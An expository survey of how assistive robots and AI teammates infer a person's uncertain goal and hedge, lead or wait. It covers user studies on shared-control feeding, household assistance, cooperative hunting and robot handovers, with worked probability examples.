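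In this system, the arm moves towards all the goals at once, weighting each by its probability. If two equally likely objects lie ahead, one slightly to each side, the sideways pulls cancel and the arm moves forward. If the arm is already directly between them, the pulls cancel completely, and it gives no help until the person shows a preference.

In shared control, both the person and the robot move the arm, so its position no longer reflects only what the person wants. A robot that inferred the goal from the arm's starting and current positions could move the arm towards A and then treat that movement as evidence that the person wanted A. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying only the likelihoods of the person's joystick inputs.

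### Grasping and feeding

In 2017, Javdani and colleagues reported three user studies that are the classic test of the method. In the two studies that used a joystick, they compared the method with policy blending, which used the simple distance rule described earlier to measure confidence.

In the grasping study, ten participants, all with experience in robotics, steered an arm to a canteen, a block and a cup. With the hedging method they finished faster (p = 0.006) and used the joystick less (p = 0.021). They also felt less in control (p = 0.007), and one participant disliked the feeling that the robot "has a mind of its own". Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hedging). This preference for blending was not statistically significant, but it surprised the researchers, because people in earlier studies had usually liked whatever made them faster.

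The recordings suggest why opinions differed. One participant who liked the hedging method only corrected the robot sideways in their trials with it, and never pushed the joystick forward or back, because the robot was already moving towards all the objects in that direction. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, which seems to have taken a different route from the one they had in mind.

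In the harder feeding task, participants had to line up a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. They had to press a button to switch modes and control the others. Javdani and colleagues analysed results from 22 people without disabilities, who tried four methods: steering alone, blending, hedging, and a fully automatic robot that chose the bite itself.

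The blending robot helped only 31% of the time. On average it took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start helping, while people using the hedging method had finished the whole alignment in 18.5 seconds. The slowest part of the job was turning the fork to point down. Every bite required this, so the hedging robot could do it immediately. With blending, people had to turn the fork themselves, and they had done most of the hard work by the time the robot identified which bite they wanted.

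People using the hedging method picked up their chosen bite more often than with blending (p = 0.0498) or no help (p = 0.021), and were faster than with either (p < 0.001). Eight of the 22 never had to switch modes. Blending was not significantly better than no help in success, time or mode switches. This time participants also liked the hedging method more than blending (p = 0.012), although they again felt less in control. The fully automatic robot was the fastest, but people complained that they couldn't choose their bite, including one who had wanted a marshmallow.

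Part of the gap between hedging and blending may come from the distance rule, which was also slow in Jain and Argall's comparison. A better threshold method would probably have started helping sooner. But it could not have started much before the fork was turned, because turning it is equally useful for every bite and so reveals little about which one the person wants. As with the walk north in the grid, hedging is useful here because it can help with a movement that serves every goal equally well.

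The camera sometimes located a bite slightly wrongly, and when people using the hedging method tried to correct the fork's position, the robot kept moving it back. Being certain which bite a person wanted didn't help, because the robot was wrong about where that bite was. Javdani and colleagues suggest reducing the help when a person seems to be making such corrections.

### Wrapping gifts

In the third study, the person and the robot worked separately. The person had to tie a ribbon around each of four boxes in a row, and the robot had to stamp each one. They could not comfortably work on the same box at once, so the robot had to predict which box the person would go to next and choose another.

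The hidden goal is the person's next box, but Q_g is now the robot's cost of reaching the nearest box that the person is not using. If the person is heading for one of the two boxes on the left, the robot can start moving to the right without first inferring which one.

Javdani and colleagues compared this with a robot that predicted which box the person would choose until one box reached a probability of 50%, then picked a different box for itself and stopped watching. A third robot stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance. The table gives results for the 26 participants they analysed, out of 28 recruited. A collision means the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's.

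| | Hedging | Predict, then act | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Robot's average time | 64.6 s | 56.7 s | 46.4 s |
| Average time for the whole task | 65.9 s | 60.6 s | 58.6 s |

People spent less time idle with the hedging robot than with the fixed one (0.46 vs. 1.62 seconds, p = 0.048). But the team took significantly longer to finish with hedging than with either alternative. The robot was usually the last to finish, and it moved more slowly when it replanned continually. The other two versions could use a planner that computes an efficient movement in advance, which is possible only once the destination is settled.

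Participants rated the robots lower after a collision and otherwise showed no clear preference between methods. The collisions are weak evidence for hedging, because the predict-then-act robot both chose a single prediction and ignored everything the person did afterwards. A robot that committed to one box but kept watching the person might have avoided most of the collisions and still moved faster.

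### When the likeliest goal closes off another

So far a wrong guess has only wasted time, but it can also make the person's real goal impossible to reach. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, studied this with CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal from their movements and what they say, then chooses actions with QMDP.

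One test is a grid puzzle in which the person wants one of four gems, most of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. In one puzzle, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. The blue gem is the most likely goal, and the shortest way to it is through Door 2, but opening that door would use up the key and put the green gem out of reach. CLIPS instead opens Door 3, which leads to both gems.

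Some invented numbers show how the average produces this choice. Blue has a probability of 0.7 and green 0.3. Door 2 takes 10 steps if the person wants blue, but incurs a penalty of 60 if they want green. Door 3 takes 13 steps for either. The average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 for Door 2 and 13 for Door 3. Door 2 becomes the better choice only when the probability of blue exceeds 0.94. The AI needs no separate rule about safety, as long as the designer sets a realistic penalty for making a goal unreachable.

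Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with an assistant that picks a goal at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan for it. In the same puzzle, that assistant opened Door 2 in 66% of cases. An assistant that always acted on the most likely goal would have opened it every time. The random-draw assistant's plans were on average 9% longer than those of CLIPS across 30 puzzles and 22% longer across 25 simulated household tasks.

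Averaging over the possible goals doesn't protect against wrong beliefs about them. In one puzzle, the person moved inefficiently, CLIPS inferred the wrong goals, and QMDP confidently took the wrong actions. Drawing a goal at random sometimes succeeded in that puzzle because it occasionally picked one that CLIPS had rated unlikely. In one household task, the assistant and the simulated person got stuck in a livelock, where both kept acting but neither made progress.

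The AI also helps more efficiently if it keeps updating its belief about the person's goal while it helps. In the puzzles, an assistant that used only the person's movements made plans 68% longer than those of CLIPS when it fixed its belief before starting to help, but only 15% longer when it kept learning from what the person did next. A hedged action is most valuable when it gives the AI time to learn in this way.

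CLIPS models the person as planning for both partners, so an assistant that had stood still might take its own inaction as a sign that the person didn't need help. To correct for this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count only the person's actions and words as evidence, as Javdani and colleagues did with the joystick.

### Useful subgoals in a household

Calculating Q_g for every possible goal becomes slow when a person could be doing any of hundreds of household tasks. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, describe a home assistant that looks for useful subgoals instead, such as having a plate on the table. It keeps 20 guesses about the person's goal, each with a predicted plan, and discards those that don't fit what the person does. Each possible subgoal gets the value

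w₁ × p × steps saved − w₂ × robot's steps − w₃ × added disorder

Here p is the share of guesses in which the subgoal is needed, and the designer sets the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The steps saved are the steps the person would need minus those the robot needs, or zero if the robot is slower. The last term makes the robot less likely to move objects needlessly, and leads it to put back any that turn out to be unnecessary.

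Suppose the person has picked up two forks. They are probably laying a table for two, but it could be the dining table or the coffee table. The robot brings two plates and hands them to the person, which is useful in either case. If it put the plates on a table instead, it would have to guess which one.

In simulated apartments, NOPA saved more time than a robot that helped only with the most probable goal. It also did better than a robot that used the same inference but chose its next action by a vote across the plans for each possible goal. Voting can miss an action that helps with several goals. If the plan for A starts with a step west and the plan for B with a step east, a step north gets no votes, even if it would help with both.

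Another robot in the comparison ignored the person's behaviour and chose the subgoal common to the largest number of possible goals. It saved little time, so a robot that hedges between goals also needs a good estimate of how likely each one is. In 40 trials with ten people, NOPA again did better than the robot that acted on the most probable goal.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, kept NOPA's planner for their household tests but replaced its inference. They trained small language models to write down several possible goals with a probability for each. Nobody had to label the training data with people's true goals. The reward for a list of goals *gᵢ* with probabilities *qᵢ* is

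Σ qᵢ × log[ P(actions | gᵢ) × P(gᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

The first sum is larger when the model gives more probability to goals that explain the person's actions and were plausible to begin with. The second is the entropy of the list, which is larger when the probability is spread across several goals. For any given list of goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule. The model therefore learns to approximate Bayesian inference in a single pass, without running a planner for each goal while the person waits.

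The researchers then removed parts of the method to see how much time the assistant still saved in simulated household tasks:

| Version of MindZero | Speed-up over a person working alone |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19.1% |
| Without checking whether goals are plausible | 17.0% |
| With only one goal at a time | 10.3% |
| Without the entropy reward | 5.2% |

Keeping a list of several possible goals nearly doubled the benefit, but only with the entropy reward. Without that reward, the model tended to become overconfident in one goal too early, and the assistant did worse than the version that never listed alternatives.

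In a separate grid task, two versions of MindZero achieved speed-ups of 23.0% and 24.5%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash achieved none. The goals predicted by GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash changed so often that the assistant kept changing direction and never picked anything up. Zhang and colleagues ran these two models without extended reasoning to keep them fast enough, and newer models may well be steadier. In the household tasks, Gemini-3-Flash achieved a 17.7% speed-up with NOPA's planner.

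Twelve people then did four household tasks in the simulator. They were 19.7% faster with MindZero and 23.4% faster with Gemini-3-Flash, but the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.24). With the small model before training, they were 2.6% faster. All three assistants used the same planner, so the study is good evidence that better inference helps real people, but it doesn't test whether hedging helps them.

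### Planning to learn

QMDP gives no value to seeking information, because it assumes the AI will learn the goal after its next step without having to ask. Suppose the person has stopped at (6,8) to take a phone call, and the AI is beside them. Under QMDP's assumption, waiting takes one step and the walk another six, for a total of seven. Asking takes two steps, which brings the total to eight, so the AI waits. The totals are the same after each step, so it keeps waiting for as long as the call lasts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify this weakness in their own system and recommend planning over future beliefs, so that the assistant can ask questions when they are worth the time.

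A compromise can also fail for every goal. Suppose the AI at (6,8) is useful only if it reaches the person's goal within six steps. If it waits, it will be too late for both A and B, but if it walks west immediately, it will be in time for A. The two choices are equally good by average distance, but the AI should be minimizing missed deadlines instead of steps. QMDP would then correctly choose to risk walking west.

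Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove QMDP's optimism in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* by training a neural network on the full problem. The network's input includes the current belief as well as the positions and the remaining tasks. In simulation, the network learns which actions work best in the long run, given how the belief is likely to change.

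In the test, a simulated person and an AI share nine tasks in a maze. Each completed task earns 100 points and each step loses 2. The table shows average scores when the AI knew the person's current task, inferred it, or had no information about it.

| Method | Task known | Task inferred | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 776.07 | 775.21 | 773.42 |
| Most probable action | 768.98 | 768.54 | 763.38 |
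| Average over the belief, similar to QMDP | 769.21 | 764.52 | 754.79 |
| Most probable task | 768.74 | 763.13 | 754.47 |

When the person's current task had to be inferred, the learned policy beat the QMDP-like method by 10.7 points, or about five steps. Most of that lead probably came from planning further ahead, including for tasks the person would choose later, rather than from handling uncertainty about the current task. The learned policy was still 6.9 points ahead when both methods were given the current task, and it did better with no information than the QMDP-like method did with perfect information.

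The QMDP-like method was also only 1.4 points better than acting on the most probable task. In this maze a wrong guess does little harm, because the AI can turn round and any task it completes still counts. Hedging helps more where the likely goals share a slow first stage, as in the feeding study, or where a wrong guess can't be undone, as with the doors and keys.

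## When the person is also reading and adapting to the AI

Partners watch each other, so a person may change course because of something the AI did. Their movement then reveals less about their own goal than the standard update assumes, because that update treats the person as ignoring the AI.

### Evidence that the AI created

Suppose the person and the AI are both at (6,8), with A and B tied, and the AI takes a step west. The person wants B but steps west too, either out of politeness or because they think the AI knows something they don't. With β = 1, this raises the AI's probability for A from 0.5 to 0.881. The AI takes another step west, the person follows again, and the probability rises to 0.982. The AI is now confident enough to commit to A, although the person is only walking that way because the AI went first.

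Counting only the person's own inputs, as Javdani and colleagues did, doesn't help here, because the person really did take both steps. The likelihood has to depend on the AI's last action, *a*, as well as on the goal:

new odds of A to B = old odds of A to B × P(m | A, a) ÷ P(m | B, a)

As a simple model, suppose that at each step the person copies the AI's move with probability *f*, whatever their goal, and otherwise moves as before. After the AI has stepped west, the likelihood of the person stepping west is f + (1 − f) × 0.711 if they want A and f + (1 − f) × 0.096 if they want B. The evidence shrinks quickly as *f* rises:

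| Probability of copying the AI | Odds of A to B multiplied by | Belief in A after one step | Belief in A after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.39 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If *f* is 0.5, the probability of A is only 0.935 after the person has followed the AI all six steps to A. If the person instead decided once, at the start, whether to follow the AI the whole way, the probability would be only 0.53, because a follower would take six steps west without a mistake whichever goal they had.

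A step east, against the AI's lead, is still full-strength evidence for B. Its likelihood is (1 − f) × 0.711 under B and (1 − f) × 0.096 under A, so the factor 1 − f cancels and the odds still change by a factor of 7.39. The reverse is true for people who avoid the AI's destination, as many participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, because a step away from the AI is then the weak evidence. A designer must therefore measure how people respond to the AI in the actual task, or have the AI hold still at a tie until the person has moved.

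The AI can also change a person's route by changing their surroundings. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a helper that fetches keys and opens doors for an agent whose goal it doesn't know. In one example, the agent wants to reach a red goal and sets off to fetch the key to a blue door. After a few steps, the helper's probability for the red goal has risen from 0.5 to about 0.8, so the helper fetches the key and opens the door. The agent turns towards the open door and reaches the goal after 11 steps instead of 17.

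Once the door is open, the agent's earlier walk towards the key looks like a detour. A method that compares whole plans, such as Ramírez and Geffner's, could count that walk as evidence against the red goal. The helper therefore restarts its cost calculation whenever a door opens or someone picks up a key, and uses its current belief as the new prior. Earlier moves still count as evidence, but they are judged on the map as it was when the agent made them. In the model that Shen and colleagues use, however, the agent responds only to the state of the world, not to what the helper seems to be planning. A person who saw the helper walking to the blue key might wait by the door.

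### Predicting how the person will respond

An AI can consider its influence on people when it chooses its own goal. Self-driving car researchers call this technique *conditional behaviour prediction*, in which the car predicts what other drivers will do given each plan it might follow. Their models learn from very large driving datasets, and comparable datasets don't exist for most kinds of teamwork. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the learned model with a formula.

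They separate the goal the person has now, *h*, from the goal the person will end up with, *k*, once the robot has chosen its own goal, *r*:

P(k | r) = Σ P(k | h, r) × b(h)

The sum runs over all the goals the person may have now, and b(h) is the ordinary Bayesian belief. P(k | h, r) is a Boltzmann distribution that favours goals close to the person, close to their present goal and far from the robot's goal. Favouring goals far from the robot's suits the task Pandya and colleagues studied, where the two partners should go to different places. If the partners wanted to meet, the distribution would have to favour goals close to the robot's instead.

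Suppose the AI believes the person's goal is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and people switch to the other goal with probability 0.6 if the AI takes theirs. If the AI goes to A, the person ends up at A with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If the AI goes to B, the probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. The original belief of 0.7 is a poor forecast of where the person ends up in both cases.

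A considerate robot should avoid making people change their minds. Pandya and colleagues first had the robot choose the goal that changed its belief about the person least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In simulation, both partners kept switching goals. This objective penalises every change in the belief, even a rise from 0.7 to 0.88 in the probability that the person will keep their goal, so the robot switched goals to hold its belief steady. When the robot instead maximised the probability that the person would keep their most likely goal, both partners stopped switching.

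When β is low for every goal, the robot infers that the person is undecided and takes the lead. It then picks the goal that minimises its own travel distance plus the person's distance to the goal they are likely to choose in response. CASA would instead hand control to the person, in case they have an unlisted goal. Pandya and colleagues can interpret low values as indecision only because they assume that both partners know the complete list of goals. If the list is incomplete, their robot will also take the lead when the person is pursuing a goal it doesn't know about.

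In the experiment, 21 people moved an on-screen figure with their hand to collect diamonds alongside a simulated robot. Each person played four 45-second games with each of three robots. The first ignored the person and always went to the nearest diamond. The second inferred the person's target and chose a different diamond. The third used conditional prediction.

| | Ignores the person | Reacts to the person | Conditional prediction |
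|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds collected by the team | 18.9 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| Hesitation before moving | 0.95 s | 1.2 s | 0.87 s |
| "I often changed target because of the robot" (agreement, 1 to 5) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Ranked first | 19% | 33% | 47% |

All three differences in diamonds were significant (p < 0.001). The robot that ignored people was easy to predict, so they could plan around it, while the reactive robot and its partners were adapting to each other. But ignoring the partner works only if the partner gives way. In the simulations, that robot's team reached an average of 7.7 goals when the person adapted and 3.2 when the person never did. The team with the conditional prediction robot averaged 6.4 goals with the adaptive person and 8.6 with the one who never adapted.

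### The "Imagined We"

Partners can also avoid this mutual guessing by thinking of themselves as a team with one goal. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert calls this *joint commitment*, in which people commit to pursuing a goal "as a body" and none of them can cancel the commitment alone. Tang, Gong and colleagues turned this idea into a Bayesian model in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (2022).

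Each partner imagines a single mind, "We", that controls everybody's movements, and keeps a belief about what "We" is pursuing. At each step, the partner draws a goal at random from this belief, plans the best joint action for that goal, and carries out their own part. They then observe what everyone did and update:

new b(goal) ∝ P(everyone's actions | goal) × b(goal)

The sign ∝ means the results must still be divided by their total. "Everyone" includes the partner doing the inference. If the AI and the person both step west from the tie at (6,8), and each step multiplies the odds by 7.39, the odds that "We" is going to A are 54.6 to 1 after one joint step. If they step in opposite directions, the odds stay at 1 to 1 and both draw again.

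The AI therefore counts its own movement as evidence. This was a mistake in the first example, but here it is intentional, because the model infers where the team is going, and that depends partly on the AI's own movement. This feedback helps the partners converge on a goal, but the AI would be wrong to assume that the person had wanted that goal all along.

Tang and colleagues tested the Imagined We model with a hunting game. Eleven groups of three students chased one, two or four stags on a screen without talking. The stags were faster than the hunters, so a group did best by chasing one together, and every touch earned the whole group a point. They compared the students with two kinds of simulated team. In one, each hunter used the model, and in the other, the hunters had learned by trial and error, with all of them receiving the same reward. With a single stag, the two simulated teams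 were identical.

The reward-sharing team scored less and less as the number of stags rose, although the researchers had trained it separately for each number. The Imagined We team's scores didn't change significantly, and the students scored highest with four stags. Tang and colleagues suggest that people were more flexible because the third hunter could go after another stag when two had one under control. Their model always sends all three hunters after the same stag.

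The 2022 study placed simulated hunters only into recordings of human games, where the people couldn't react to them. In a later study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), people and simulated hunters played together live. Mixed teams with Imagined We hunters performed about as well as all-human teams, and participants experienced the teamwork similarly. Replacing more of the people with reward-sharing hunters worsened both performance and experience.

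Demonstration videos for *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* illustrate the difference. In one, an Imagined We hunter follows one person's target, switches to another when a second person joins the chase, then returns to the target both people are chasing. In another, a reward-sharing hunter keeps chasing its own target until the two people stop working together. These games were selected, but they show how one uncommitted partner can break up a team. The experiments don't show that an AI needs an imagined "We" to work well with people, because they didn't include an AI that simply inferred the people's target and joined them.

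*Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) models joint goals with a separate mind for each partner. Two simulated agents in a small maze have to press the same button, red or blue. Each agent assigns probabilities to four possibilities: both press red, both press blue, the first presses red and the second blue, or the reverse. An agent can therefore represent a disagreement, which the Imagined We model can't. Each agent chooses its movements partly for efficiency and partly for how clearly they reveal its intention.

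When neither agent has a strong preference, they gradually settle on one colour by watching each other. When only one of them knows the right colour, it takes a five-step route round the edge of the maze instead of the three-step route through the central corridor. The corridor leads to both buttons, so the shorter route would reveal the colour only at the last step. In the grid, an AI can give such a signal without taking extra steps. To get from (6,1) to A, it has to take six steps west and seven north in any order, so it can show its destination at once by going west first. The simulations show that this kind of mutual inference can work, but the two agents had almost the same model of the task, and a person and an AI may not.

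### What the person believes about the AI

Signals help only if people understand them. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, give an example in which a person and an AI need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. The person is nearer to the hydrant. An AI that expects the person to take the nearer tool will go the long way round to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching, the AI can head for the hydrant, and the person will see this and fetch the extinguisher, which is quicker for the team.

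To plan like this, the AI needs a model of what the person thinks the AI's goal is. Yu and colleagues use Bayes' rule with the roles reversed, so that the AI's movements are the evidence. They assume that people interpret the AI's movements as if a person had made them. A neural network trained on recorded games supplies the likelihoods. It predicted 79% of people's moves correctly, compared with 45% for a model that assumed people take the shortest path.

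People were poor at inferring the goal of an AI that hadn't been trained to make its goal clear. When 300 participants watched four to eight of its moves and chose between two possible goals, they were right only 55 to 60% of the time. They did better when the researchers had trained the AI to make its goal easy to infer, and best when that training used the realistic model of human movement.

In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AIs. The two partners earned a bonus if both reached a star or both reached a triangle. The AI that accounted for people's beliefs did significantly better than all the others, including one that modelled how people move but not what they infer (p < 0.0001). In one layout, it moved up early to signal the star, and 10 of 12 people went there too. An AI trained only with copies of itself moved down, which revealed little, and 5 of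 13 people reached the same kind of goal as the AI. In simulations where the person paid no attention to the AI's intentions, the AI that accounted for beliefs lost its advantage, scoring 0.58 on average compared with 0.63 for the AI that modelled only movement.

An AI can also show the person what it has inferred about them. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) tested this in a version of the workshop, with 279 people playing the worker. The fetcher multiplied a station's probability by 0.05 whenever the worker moved away from it, and committed to a station once its probability exceeded 0.95. In a tie, it took a hedged action if there was one and otherwise waited. One group never saw the stations the fetcher still considered possible, another always saw them, and a third could press a button to see them.

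The display made no significant difference to the number of steps (p = 0.965), the time taken (p = 0.928), satisfaction scores (p = 0.11) or reported workload (p = 0.235). Amitai and colleagues still conclude from participants' written comments that it improved how people perceived the collaboration. Of those without the display, 36% were confused by the fetcher's behaviour, while 49% of those who always saw the display described deliberately trying to influence the fetcher. ChatGPT identified these themes and one of the researchers checked them. The comments are weak evidence of a better experience, as satisfaction scores didn't differ significantly.

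The comments are more useful as evidence about how people move. Even without the display, 40% of participants emphasised signalling their station early, so they weren't simply taking efficient routes. Suppose someone going to A in the grid signals this by starting with a step north only 8% of the time, instead of 44%. If the list of possible goals includes D, straight ahead at (6,10), a first step north should multiply the odds of D to A by about 9 instead of 1.61. An AI that ignores signalling would raise the odds of D too little after that step.

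### Leading and following

By going first, an AI can end a tie sooner, but it may also replace the person's goal with its own. Suppose the AI at (6,8) leads the way to A without waiting. The person is equally likely to want A or B, and someone who wants B follows anyway with probability 0.8. As before, meeting the person is worth 6 and a wrong trip loses 12. If someone who wanted B follows the AI to A, the two still meet, but being in the wrong place costs the person K. Leading is then worth on average

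0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × [0.8 × (6 − K) − 0.2 × 12] = 4.2 − 0.4 × K

Waiting for a person who is about to turn is worth 3.14. If the person doesn't mind where they go, K is zero and the AI should lead. If they then have to walk the 12 steps to B, leading is worth −0.6. The AI should wait whenever K is more than about 2.65. A designer who measures only how soon the two meet leaves out K, so the AI will always lead.

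The experiments that favour leading could not reveal this problem because participants lost nothing by going along with the AI. One diamond or stag was as good as another, and the star and the triangle carried the same bonus. Participants in the fetcher study had a station of their own, but the AI only followed them. There is therefore good evidence for leading when the person has no preference between goals, but much less when they already have a goal of their own.

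Leading the person also affects what the AI learns. Completed trips give a sound estimate of β only if the person chose the destination. If the AI led them there, the arrival shows only where they ended up, but the record will suggest that the AI guessed right. The designer can leave these trips out of the data, or ask some people on arrival whether they would have gone there anyway.

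## What wrong, early and late commitments cost in tests

An AI teammate can act on the wrong goal, act on the right goal before the person is ready, act on it too late to be of much use, or keep switching between goals. Most user studies report how well the whole system performed, which doesn't separate the effects of these errors. Two experiments, one from 2016 and one from 2026, come closer to separating them.

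### Often wrong, but quick to correct

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) reports a web browser experiment whose analysis covered 196 people. Each person controlled a figure that shared five or six tasks with a virtual robot. Either partner could complete some tasks alone by reaching them. The other tasks needed both partners at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait.

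Participants clicked on the task they wanted to do next, and their figure moved to it. They played the same 15 layouts with three robots. The fixed robot planned at the start and changed its plan only if the plan became infeasible. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task. The predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. For half the participants, it was given the goal as soon as they clicked. For the other half, it inferred the goal using Bayes' rule with a Boltzmann likelihood and acted on the most probable one.

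The robot that had to infer the goal was wrong in about 27% of time steps, ranging from 15% in the easiest layout to 41% in the hardest. Teams still finished 0.47 seconds faster with it than with the reactive robot. With a robot that knew the goal, they finished 0.69 seconds faster than with the reactive one, so the inferring robot provided roughly two thirds of that time saving. The share is approximate because different people played with the two predictive robots. In a direct comparison, the gap between those two was 0.34 seconds, rather than the 0.22 seconds obtained by subtracting one saving from the other.

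The reactive robot learned the person's choice only when they arrived, so it always responded late, while the inferring robot sometimes guessed wrong. Responding late hurt performance more than occasional wrong guesses did, and it also led to more wasted trips. The person and the reactive robot competed for the same one-person task 14.6% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the inferring robot and 1.5% for the one with perfect knowledge. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the inferring robot 0.91 points above the reactive one.

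### Why the errors were cheap

The inferring robot redivided the remaining tasks whenever the person's movement changed its estimate of their goal, so a wrong guess usually took it only a short way in the wrong direction. Any task it completed counted, even if it had chosen that task because of a wrong guess. It completed 1.7 more of the 39 one-person tasks than the robot with perfect knowledge did, and Liu and colleagues suspect that wrong guesses were the reason.

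On the grid, the effect of a wrong guess depends largely on what the AI does while it is wrong. For example, the AI could break the initial tie in favour of B on the earlier trip of four steps north and six west to A.

| What the AI does | Share of the person's steps with the wrong goal | AI reaches A on step |
|---|---|---|
| Picks B, walks north first and keeps watching | 40% | 13 |
| Waits until A passes 0.95 | 0% | 18 |
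| Picks B, walks east first and keeps watching | 40% | 21 |
| Picks B and walks there without watching | 100% | 25 |

An AI that is wrong about the goal for 40% of the trip can therefore arrive five steps before one that never picks a wrong goal, as long as its first steps help with both the wrong goal and the right one. Liu and colleagues' robot was in a similar situation, although its wrong guesses did some harm.

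The study's design probably makes errors look less harmful than they would be elsewhere. Participants chose only the destination, and the program then moved their figure along a preset curve that started off to one side and gradually bent towards the task. Liu and colleagues chose a curve because a straight path would have revealed the goal almost immediately. The 27% error rate therefore depends on the shape of the curve, which also guaranteed that the robot's wrong guesses would be corrected. They may not be corrected when a person hesitates or turns round.

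The clock also stopped while participants chose their next task, so the recorded times leave out any time they spent working out what the robot was doing. And because the robot was virtual, it could turn round without any risk of spilling something or hitting someone.

### Handing over a tool too early

In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a different error in robots that learn from demonstrations. They used vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models have no explicit list of goals and no threshold for committing. They learn what to do, and when, by imitating recorded demonstrations.

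For each task, the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations in which one person assembled something at a table while another steered a robot arm to help. The robot fetched parts and handed over screwdrivers without spoken requests. After training, it sometimes handed over an object before the person had put out a hand.

This happens because these models plan 16 movements at a time, which is 1.6 seconds at the recorded speed. The robot carries out some of them, then looks again and replans. In a demonstration image recorded 0.8 seconds before the arm starts a handover, the person is still working, but the next 16 recorded movements are eight of waiting and eight of handing over. The model therefore learns that a handover can follow an image of a busy person. The same is true of each of the last 15 images before a handover. Xu and colleagues call this *action leakage*.

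In the recording, the person's hand appeared in time. With a new partner, a similar image doesn't show whether a hand is about to appear, and the robot sometimes starts moving anyway. Even a small false start takes the arm to a position where it never waited in the demonstrations, which makes it more likely to complete the handover. If the robot stops each sequence before it switches from waiting to helping, the robot stays still until the person signals.

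A simple precaution is for the robot to make only a few movements before looking again. But this makes it jerkier and slower to commit, and it can still switch from waiting to helping during even a short sequence.

### Steering towards waiting

Xu and colleagues' alternative needs no retraining. A program first finds the places where the arm usually waited in the demonstrations. When the arm is near one of them, the model generates 16 candidate sequences. Each gets a reward *r* between 0 and 1, which is higher if the arm would end up close to the waiting place, and a weight of

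exp(2 × r)

A sequence that stays can therefore get up to 7.39 times the weight of one that leaves. The program resamples the candidate sequences by weight while the model is still refining them, then picks the one with the highest reward. If the arm is close to the waiting place and at least one candidate would stay there, the program also shifts the commanded position most of the way back to that place. Xu and colleagues warn that the robot may never leave if the pull is too strong.

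Choosing a waiting sequence whenever one is sampled works like a very high threshold for committing. If 90% of the model's sequences would start a handover, at least one of 16 independent samples would wait in 81% of cases, and so would the robot. If 99% would start a handover, the robot would wait in only 15% of cases. The resampling makes the robot even more cautious. Once the person puts out a hand, nearly every candidate should move, and the robot moves too.

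In one test, a partner sat motionless for five minutes beside a robot that was ready to hand something over. When the robot carried out 12 movements at a time, it made an average of seven premature handovers without steering and none with it. Without steering, the arm also moved a total of 0.99 metres when it should have been waiting, compared with 0.06 metres with steering.

Steering raised the robot's average reaction time over 50 handovers from 0.285 to 0.403 seconds. That would add 1.2 seconds in total to the longest assembly task, which has ten handovers and took about five and a half minutes to demonstrate. This small delay is worthwhile if steering prevents even one or two unwanted handovers.

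The figure of seven comes from only two runs, though. A second test with eight runs per setting gave much lower numbers:

| Movements carried out before looking again | Premature handovers without steering | With steering and pull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

With 12 movements, the average number of errors was 0.2 in one test and seven in the other, so the error rate evidently varies a lot between situations. In the second test, steering made a clear difference only when the robot carried out all 16 movements. A motionless partner may also be an easy case, since Xu and colleagues noticed more false starts when the person moved.

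### Sixteen people build a radio

Xu and colleagues then asked 16 people to assemble a radio with two versions of the robot. One carried out four movements at a time without steering, and the other carried out 12 at a time with steering. Neither version made a premature handover, so the study compares two ways of preventing that error but can't show how it would have affected the participants.

The steered version finished significantly sooner. It made more mistakes that it could fix on its own, such as having to grasp a part again, but had fewer failures that required a researcher to reset the arm. Eleven participants preferred it, mostly because it seemed smoother and faster.

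It also bumped into people's hands more often, with eight collisions compared with one (an average of 0.5 per person compared with 0.06, p < 0.05). Most were light touches, and nobody mentioned them as a source of discomfort. Steering only has an effect at the waiting places, and seven of the eight collisions happened elsewhere, so Xu and colleagues blame the longer sequences. With longer sequences, the robot looks less often and is slower to notice where a hand is.

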